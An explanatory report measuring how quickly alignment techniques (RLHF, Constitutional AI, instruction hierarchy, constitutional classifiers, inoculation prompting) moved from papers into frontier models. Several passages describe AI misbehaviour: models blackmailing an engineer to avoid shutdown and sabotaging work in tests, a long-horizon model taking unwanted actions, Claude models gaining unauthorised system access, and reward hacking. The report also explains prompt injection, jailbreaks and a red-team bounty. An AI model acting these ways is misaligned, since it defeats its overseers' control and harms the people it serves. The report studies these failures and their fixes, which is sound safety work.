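# Whether the lag from alignment paper to frontier deployment has shortened since 2020

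## How the lag from paper to deployment is measured

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. Some techniques change the model during training, while others act around the finished model, like a filter that blocks a harmful answer before the user sees it. Researchers usually describe a technique in a paper, often with experiments on small systems, and a company may later build it into a product. The adoption lag is the time between the paper and the product. Several recent techniques seem to have reached products within months, while an earlier one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took years. How much of that change is real depends partly on which paper and which product one chooses, and the early history of RLHF allows a surprising range of choices.

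Frontier models are those among the most capable in existence when they are released. Nearly all of them are large language models, which companies build in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the difference in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asks GPT-3, which has only been pretrained, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it may produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Outsiders learn which techniques went into a model mainly from its system card, a document the company publishes with the model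 to describe its tests and safeguards.

The lag matters because it affects which alignment research can be used in the first models able to do serious damage. If those models are two years away, a technique that needs five years to get from paper to product will come too late, and a researcher starting today would do better to improve methods that companies already use. If the lag is six months, an idea from next year could still help. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge" in a statement that appeared in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

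### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, which is easy for a video game with points and hard for a robot that should clean a table. If the rule is badly written, a program can score well without doing the job.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten rule with one that a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's choices. The team came from OpenAI and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and worked on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. The reward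 model then learned to predict these choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the moments of clip A. Only the gap between the two sums counts. If they are equal, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 50%. If A's sum is one point higher the chance is 73%, and with two points it is 88%. Fitting the reward model means shifting its parameters until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. The team also built in an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people slip even on obvious pairs.

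The program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's score while people compared clips of its new behaviour. This kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in an out-of-date reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and most of the standard tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand.

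None of this involved language. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran the same loop at OpenAI on language models, with pairs of summaries of Reddit posts in place of video clips. Their data came to 64,832 comparisons. The reward now attached to a whole summary, and the score that the language model trained on had a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

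Here x is the post, y the summary and r the reward model's score. The fraction divides the summary's probability under the model in training (RL) by its probability under the starting model (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning), which had only learned to imitate human summaries. The logarithm is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as training makes the summary more likely. Weighted by β, this term penalizes the model for drifting away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

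People preferred summaries from a model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five points.

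Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took the method to GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, and from one task to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers typed. This is the InstructGPT paper, and its recipe has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
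2. The reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, as Ouyang and colleagues describe, and a separate model of 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the model from step 1 wrote answers and the reward model scored them. An algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model towards higher scores, again with a penalty for drift.

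A model that has been through only step 1 is a supervised model. It also needs steps 2 and 3 to be an RLHF model, and the deployment date depends on this difference.

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the full GPT-3. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but the team found no significant improvement on bias. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language survey for engineers, reports that for the largest model the supervised step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a thousand trillion operations a second. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the whole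 procedure at under 2% of the computing and data that pretraining needs. The need for computing and data is therefore a poor explanation for a delay of several years. OpenAI worried more about what it called an "alignment tax", because RLHF lowered scores on some academic language tests and companies are less likely to adopt a technique that makes a product worse. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in during reinforcement learning removed most of the loss.

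### Nine lags for one technique

Any of the three papers could mark the start of the lag. Christiano and colleagues posted theirs in June 2017, Stiennon and colleagues in September 2020, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* went online on 4 March 2022.

The end is just as open. OpenAI deployed an early InstructGPT in January 2021 on its API, the interface through which software developers pay to use its models. That was a beta, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* described it as a pilot with select customers. On 27 January 2022 the company made InstructGPT the default on the API. ChatGPT, free and open to the public, followed on 30 November 2022. Counting from calendar month to calendar month, the lags are these:

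| Start | Beta on the API, January 2021 | Default on the API, January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on learning from human preferences, June 2017 | 43 months | 55 months | 65 months |
| Summarisation paper, September 2020 | 4 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | −14 months | −2 months | 8 months |

Every lag in the table is calculated correctly, yet the longest and shortest differ by 79 months. One could present RLHF as a technique that a company shipped more than a year before describing it (bottom-left cell), or as one that went unused for over five years (top-right cell). The negative lag in the first case may reflect when the company chose to publish.

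The lag could also be measured from starting points outside the table. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), OpenAI first showed training from human feedback on a language model, GPT-2, in September 2019, 38 months before ChatGPT. The starting point could also be earlier than 2017. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered the basic approach, and they named two 2012 papers as close relatives, one for the overall method and one for the way of asking people to compare clips. They described their own contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, that is, to large neural networks and much harder tasks. Measuring from the 2012 papers could make the lag more than ten years.

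### Which early models OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning

Two of the three end dates are problematic because OpenAI did not use RLHF to train the models it released on those dates. The table does not show this.

Ouyang and colleagues note that the InstructGPT models in the January 2021 API beta were trained only on demonstrations, which is step 1 of the recipe above. Users of those models supplied many of the prompts for the paper. The beta was therefore a source of data for RLHF rather than a deployment of it.

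The January 2022 case is less clear, because OpenAI's announcement was ambiguous about which training method it had deployed. The main text named RLHF as the core technique behind InstructGPT and said that OpenAI's alignment research had reached its product for the first time. A footnote added that the models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data but with a "similar but slightly different training method", and that details would come in a later publication. Few readers seem to have noticed. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one reader's correction. Its writer had spent months discussing with dozens of people odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models on the API, as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), which also circulated as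 *OpenAI's alignment plans*, did not clear this up, since it described RLHF as "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today".

OpenAI published the training details around the end of November 2022, in an index of models for researchers. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) lists the same training methods. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, on human demonstrations and on answers by earlier models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI's June 2023 list of API models, which *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023) reproduces, also describes text-davinci-002 as "trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning".

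The first model on the API trained with reinforcement learning was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* called it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", and Scale was in a position to know because it was the labelling company that supplied the feedback. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT two days later, it wrote that it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection (OpenAI, 2022).

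Moving the end date from January to November 2022 increases the lag since the 2017 paper from 55 to 65 months.

January 2022 is still a reasonable date if the question is only when human ratings began to shape a commercial language model. FeedME does depend on human judgement, since the labellers' ratings decided which answers the model would imitate. text-davinci-002 may also have learned partly by copying RLHF models. One commenter under the LessWrong post reports asking Leike which models had written the top-rated answers, and he replied "a mix of previously trained models". OpenAI did not specify whether that mix included RLHF models.

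The later month is still the better date for RLHF. FeedME trains the model to copy a fixed set of good answers, whereas in RLHF the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one, good or bad, gets a score that changes what it writes next. Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning a reward and training against it in 2017, when training on good examples was already ordinary practice. The two generations of model also behaved differently. When Scale gave both models 250 Yelp reviews to classify without worked examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002. When both summarised the opening paragraphs of 60 Wikipedia articles, text-davinci-003's summaries were about 65% longer. OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

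### One rule for every technique

A trend in the lag can be measured only if every technique has the same kind of start and end point. For RLHF, the lag to ChatGPT is 65 months from the 2017 paper but eight months from the InstructGPT paper. Suppose a newer technique also has a lag of eight months, measured from the paper in which a company describes its own version to the product that uses it. Compared with the 65-month figure for RLHF, adoption would seem to have become eight times faster, but the whole improvement would come from using a different kind of start date.

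An idea paper is the first to set out a technique, whatever system its authors tested it on. A deployment paper is a company's description of a technique it is using, or is about to use, in its own product. For RLHF, these are the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. The adoption lag here is the time from the idea paper to the first general release of a frontier model that its developer trained or guarded with the technique. Other dates appear where they would change the answer.

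The idea paper is the better starting point because the question is how long knowledge takes to reach products. A company decides when to write up what it has already built, so the date of a deployment paper depends heavily on its publishing habits. However, starting from the idea paper can count time before there was any product to deploy the idea in. For part of RLHF's 65 months, no company was selling a general-purpose language model, so that part of the lag reflects the state of the industry as much as the speed of adoption.

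"General release" means that anyone can sign up or buy access, which excludes the 2021 pilot. ChatGPT launched as a "research preview" but was open to everyone, and text-davinci-003 had gone on sale two days earlier, so the month is the same whichever release is used. "Guarded" includes techniques that don't change the model's parameters, such as input and output filters.

Deciding what counts as one technique is harder. The 2012 forerunners had the basic idea of learning a reward from people's preferences, so a literal reading of "first paper" would start there. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to the 2017 work on robots and Atari games. This report uses that origin because it is the earliest version that resembles what OpenAI later deployed. Later variants raise a similar question. *Large Language Models* describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as training on pairs of preferred and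 rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. DPO could be treated as a new technique with its own start date, or as a late form of RLHF with a 2017 start date. Counting each variant as a new technique makes lags look short, so the report should give both dates when a recent technique is a variant of an older one.

Some papers have no end date yet, and leaving them out makes recent lags look shorter than they are (a bias known as truncation). End dates are also only as reliable as the company's disclosures. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 but didn't clearly describe how it was trained until ten months later, in an index it has since taken down. System cards have made end dates easier to establish, but a company can still leave out a technique or describe it as loosely as OpenAI did in that announcement.

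## The case that the lag fell from years to months

By the rule above, RLHF took 65 months to get from its idea paper to a general release. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted several newer techniques much faster. Two reached customers about three months after the paper, and a third after four. Anthropic was already using another technique when the papers on it came out. The claim that the lag has shortened rests mainly on these cases.

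### Constitutional AI

RLHF needs tens of thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave part of that work to a language model. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model uses these principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful, while people still judge which is more helpful.

In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers:

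1. The researchers take a model that RLHF has made helpful but not cautious, and give it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app for the job.
2. They show the model one of the principles, picked at random, and tell it to criticise its answer. It replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They tell it to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against the idea.
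4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have four rewrites. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers.

The team used 182,831 such prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. The training set also included ordinary helpful answers to keep the new model useful.

The second stage is RLHF with a language model judging the answers. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model reads both as a multiple-choice question, together with one of the principles, and the probabilities it puts on the two options become the training label (for example, 70% for the first answer and 30% for the second). Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels that only picked the better answer, probably because the model's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. A preference model (another name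 for the reward model in RLHF) learns from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then goes on as usual.

To test the result, crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better answer at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The team converted these choices into chess-style Elo scores. Models with 52 billion parameters that had been through both stages scored as significantly less harmful than RLHF models, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the RLHF models had learned from older ratings that probably rewarded dodging. With too much training, the models also began to add stock reassurances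 to their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The Constitutional AI paper appeared in December 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public three months later, on 14 March 2023. Companies such as Notion and Quora had already tested Claude privately for some months, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023). If the test version already used the method, the lag to the first outside user was close to zero. The three-month figure assumes that the public version used Constitutional AI, which Anthropic did not name in the announcement. Anthropic wrote only that Claude was based on its research into "training helpful, honest, and harmless AI systems". In November 2025 it still listed reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the method's second stage, among the techniques behind its newest model.

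Constitutional AI is also a variant of RLHF. The Constitutional AI paper describes the method as improving on RLHF and partly replacing it, and most of the second stage is the same as in RLHF. The lag from the 2017 RLHF paper to Claude is 69 months.

### The instruction hierarchy

A chatbot's developer writes a system message that sets out its job, the user types requests, and tools such as web search return pages that anyone could have written. Language models used to give all of this text roughly the same authority, so a stranger could send an AI email assistant a message telling it to ignore its instructions and forward the whole inbox, and the assistant might do it. This attack is called prompt injection.

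Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions from the system message, then the user, then text from tools. The model should follow a lower-priority instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. If they conflict, it should ignore the lower-priority instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

The team generated the training examples automatically, using a different method for each situation. For compatible instructions, a model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits them across different levels of the hierarchy. The model being trained learns to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, it learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To get realistic attacks through web pages, OpenAI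 used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections, rewarding it for each one that confused the target model. OpenAI then put the injections in search results and trained the target to answer as if they weren't there.

The baseline was GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same further training but without the hierarchy examples. Compared with it, defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, the largest gain. The team had deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent) and injections through tools other than web browsing. Robustness to those rose by up to 34%, so the model had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. General ability stayed about the same, but the model got worse on two sets of harmless prompts that the team had written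 to look like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without the training worked far less well.

The instruction hierarchy paper dates from April 2024. On 18 July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini and wrote that the version in its API was "the first model to apply our instruction hierarchy method" (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). Because OpenAI named the method, the model and the release date, this three-month lag is the best documented in the series.

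The weak point of this example is that GPT-4o mini may not count as a frontier model. It was OpenAI's cheap option, which replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT. It beat GPT-4 on a public leaderboard of chat preferences at the time, but it was not among the most capable models of July 2024, and a strict reading of "frontier model" would move the end date later. The work was also unfinished. OpenAI later built a new training set for the same behaviour and tried it on GPT-5 Mini. In OpenAI's tests, that model's score on conflicts between the system message and the user rose from 0.84 before the extra training to 0.95 after it.

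Part of the method was also older. Wallace and colleagues credit a 2021 Anthropic paper, among others, for context distillation, in which a model answers with a helpful instruction in its prompt and then learns to give the same answers without it. The lag from that paper to GPT-4o mini is 31 months.

### Constitutional classifiers

Universal jailbreaks work on nearly every question in a field. Researchers worry most about them in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a novice would need many correct answers in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that leaves the model unchanged and adds two classifiers, one that reads what the user sends and one that reads the answer as the model writes it.

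Anthropic again started from written rules. A constitution lists permitted topics, such as the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden ones, such as how to buy restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The team then translates and paraphrases these texts, wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, and has another model invent more attacks. The training data also includes harmless texts, to teach the classifiers what to let through.

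The output classifier has a hard job because it must judge an answer it has only partly seen. During training it minimises this quantity:

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After t tokens (words or pieces of words), the classifier gives a probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For a harmful answer it equals −log pₜ, which is about 0.1 when pₜ is 0.9 and 2.3 when pₜ is 0.1. The penalties add up over all the tokens, so the total is lower if the classifier gives a harmful answer a high probability early. The term L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. In use, the system cuts off the answer as soon as pₜ passes a threshold.

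Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs paid hunts for security bugs, and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions with a single strategy. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report looked like a success, but it exploited a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

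The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic trained a second version, based on its smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the guard. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website and took 23.7% more computing to run. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, whereas the 95% figure comes from automated attacks on the second version.

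The paper came out in January 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic announced it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against misuse and theft, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Opus 4 as the first model the company deployed under this standard. Anthropic listed "real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern" among the measures. The lag from paper to deployment was four months. The classifiers reuse Constitutional AI's idea of generating training data from written rules, and the lag counted from that paper would be 29 months.

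The classifiers guard Claude from outside, so they belong in the series only if alignment is defined broadly enough to include filters as well as the model's own behaviour.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presented a later version of Anthropic's filters for large-scale use. The paper credits one person with monitoring classifiers on real-world traffic, so the lag for this version may have been about zero.

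### Inoculation prompting

A coding model that is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to write programs that pass only those tests, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual remedy is to write better tests. Inoculation prompting instead adds a request for the cheat to the training prompt and leaves it out in normal use.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the effect as follows. Training changes a model most where its current behaviour is furthest from the example. Suppose that a model asked for a general solution gives a cheating answer a probability of 1%. The loss, −log 0.01, is about 4.6, and training pushes hard towards cheating. If the prompt asks for the cheat and the model already gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is only about 0.1. The model has little left to learn about cheating, though it can still pick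 up other things from the example, such as correct syntax. (The percentages are illustrative.)

The team tested this on open models, most of them small, by training them on examples that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one experiment, every programming example used to train Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, contained a cheat. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Other experiments reduced flattery in maths answers, insults in online arguments, and a false link between a restaurant's ambiance and its rating.

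The technique is sensitive to wording. In the flattery experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues list limitations, including that developers must know the bad habit in advance and that the model sometimes became more willing to carry out harmful requests.

If the explanation is right, prompts that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training should protect better against learning it. They did in four of the five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made Qwen 2 cheat before training, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but some still protected it against learning to cheat.

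Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), mostly from outside the large AI companies, coined the name in a paper published that month under the same main title. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training removed most of this effect in three datasets.

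Inoculation may only hide some of the misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out malicious answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and found misaligned answers from inoculated models under several system prompts, including a harmless one.

The lag for inoculation prompting was minus five months. Both papers on the technique date from October 2025, and Anthropic reported a month later that it was using it. But Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had used the technique on "a significant subset" of its coding environments since the training of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Jan Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* gives 22 May 2025 as the release date of both models.

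Anthropic had also gone further than the papers by using the technique in reinforcement learning, with prompts that present reward hacking as acceptable in the training environment. Wichers and colleagues tested only training on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning to future work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the technique helps in a finished Claude model, because the company changes many other things between releases.

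### The lags side by side

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 8 May 2026) described safety training that teaches a model the reasons for good conduct, partly through documents and stories. Anthropic had used methods from the post in its models since Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025.

The last column gives the lag from the older method on which each technique builds, where there is a clear one.

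| Idea paper | Technique | First general release | Lag | Lag from the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | RLHF | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months | Over 10 years (2012 papers) |
| December 2022 | Constitutional AI | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months | 69 months (RLHF) |
| April 2024 | Instruction hierarchy | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 3 months | 31 months (context distillation) |
| January 2025 | Constitutional classifiers | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 months | 29 months (Constitutional AI) |
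| October 2025 | Inoculation prompting | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 2025 | −5 months | |
| May 2026 | Training on reasons for good conduct | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | −6 months | |

Small errors in the dates would not erase the fall from 65 months to three. For example, using a bigger model in GPT-4o mini's row would probably add months, not years. Even in the last column, which is much less favourable to the claim, the figure falls from 69 months for Constitutional AI to about 30 for the next two techniques.

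The evidence is thin, though, because the table covers only six techniques and the long lag comes from one of them. It has no idea paper between June 2017 and December 2022, so it can't show whether the lag shrank gradually or dropped at once when companies began to sell chatbots. The three techniques after RLHF had lags of three, three and four months, which shows no further fall. The later negative lags reflect when Anthropic published more than how fast it worked. OpenAI made two of the six deployments and Anthropic the other four, so the table contains nothing from Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. The table is also truncated, since it lists only techniques that a company adopted.

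### From a known failure to a fix

A second measure of speed is the time from when a failure becomes public to when a developer releases a model with a fix. It doesn't depend on when, or whether, the developer writes a paper about its method.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote about prompt injection attacks on GPT-3 in September 2022, in a post that Wallace and colleagues cite. GPT-4o mini, which was trained with the instruction hierarchy, came out 22 months later. For universal jailbreaks, Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study of "Do Anything Now", a well-known example. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, 17 to 28 months after that study, with classifiers aimed at a narrow set of dangerous uses. Both fixes were partial, and developers had already trained models to resist jailbreaks in more general ways.

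The fix for agentic misalignment came much faster. Researchers test for this problem by giving a model a goal and some tools in a fictional company, then letting it discover that it can protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong. Many models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some sabotaged work. The problem showed up in Claude 4, the first model family that Anthropic checked for misalignment during training. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 went on sale on 22 May 2025. Sonnet 4.5 followed a little over four months later, on 29 September, and Leike writes that from this model on, agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" and stayed there.

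The result applies only to that test, and Anthropic achieved it partly by training Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios. The failure also existed before Anthropic found it. According to Leike, most earlier models with heavy reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o3, were willing to blackmail people too. The four months therefore measure how quickly Anthropic reacted after finding the problem.

The lag may have been shorter still in a case OpenAI reported in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experimental model, built to work alone for very long periods, that took unwanted actions during limited use by staff. The usual tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. By the time of the post, on 20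 July, limited access had been back for several weeks. OpenAI did not date the pause, but it had first announced a result from this model about two months earlier. If the trouble began after that announcement, the repair took well under two months.

This repair is not quite comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI was using the model internally, so it could switch it off without leaving customers waiting for a replacement. The public also learned of the failure and the fix on the same day. If OpenAI had never solved the problem, outsiders might not have heard of it, so a collection of such cases will tend to overrepresent quick successes.

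Another 2026 case points the other way. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, the company wrote that it could not find a single root cause and that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One contributing pattern, biased reasoning, had become rarer in successive models, which Anthropic tentatively credits to changes in its training environments. But because it identified no single cause, there is no single fix whose date would mark the end of the lag.

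That leaves three intervals with usable dates, one rough estimate and one open case, all from the same two companies. Testing may explain the difference between the blackmail problem and the 2026 incidents. Anthropic could rerun the blackmail scenarios on each new model and watch the rate fall. After the 2026 incidents, it first had to write tests for the behaviour, and it says finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still a challenge.

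## In-house safety teams and more frequent model releases

Every short lag in the table above comes from a company using its own research, so one explanation for the change may be that safety researchers now work inside the companies that train the models. They can test an idea on the real model and talk to the people preparing the next one, while a university researcher needs someone at a company to notice the idea, repeat the experiment on a much larger model and argue for it there.

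RLHF does not fit this explanation well. Christiano and colleagues invented it while working at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, and DeepMind had had a safety team since 2016, according to a February 2025 Google DeepMind hiring post. RLHF still took 65 months to reach the public. If in-house teams help explain the shorter lags since then, the teams must have grown or started doing different work.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

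Google DeepMind's alignment team has publicly described its work several times, so outsiders can follow how its priorities changed. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, August 2024) listed three "big bets": amplified oversight, which means helping people supervise systems that know more than they do; testing whether models are capable of catastrophic harm; and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A sister team, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. The alignment team ran its dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, but such tests measure a model without changing it. Most of the team's other output was papers and research tools.

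Rohin Shah, who leads the team, used to think it should simply work on whatever seemed most important. By the February 2025 hiring post, he favoured research that only a large laboratory could do, or that Google DeepMind would clearly want to use at some point, even if that was a long way off.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that their team now focuses more on "landing things in production". The team had once avoided Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It changed its approach for three reasons. Current models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over. Choices made now may also shape later systems. And if Gemini models soon drive AI research, those are the models that need aligning. In a new area of work, Deep Alignment, the team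 looks for projects that should generalise to future systems, then works with the Gemini teams to get them into the product. The team has also helped to put probes, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity, into production, and to build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally.

Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, admitted that their team's focus on future systems had probably made it late to useful work on present ones. Their example was research inspired by the persona selection model, a theory that post-training mostly picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Job adverts rarely include such admissions, which makes this one more believable. But the same post lists a focus on much more capable future systems as a difference between the team and its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI. Putting research into practice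 takes up a growing share of the team's effort, though the post gives no figure.

Google DeepMind had an in-house safety team for most of a decade before the team made getting its work into products a priority. Working inside the company made short lags possible, but for years the researchers had reasons not to pursue them. The evidence that the lag has shortened at Google DeepMind is weak, because Shah and Farquhar do not give dates for any particular technique's move from paper to Gemini, and they write that most of the team's work on safeguards is unpublished.

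Being inside a large company can also slow safety teams down. In the 2025 post, Shah acknowledged that bureaucracy at Google DeepMind adds delays, but he thought they mattered little because researchers can work on other projects while they wait. That is a reasonable argument about the team's output, but the waiting still counts toward the adoption lag.

### Teams that grew and teams that closed

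According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind's alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled in about 20 months. It then had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted.

OpenAI, by contrast, closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. It had set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team's leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned that May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs, Fortune (2024) reported that month. By August at least eight more researchers had left, Fortune (2024) found. They included John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's RLHF recipe, and Jeffrey Wu, a lead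 author on the InstructGPT paper.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company (Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October, the company defended firing several safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust. The researchers argued that the firings would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

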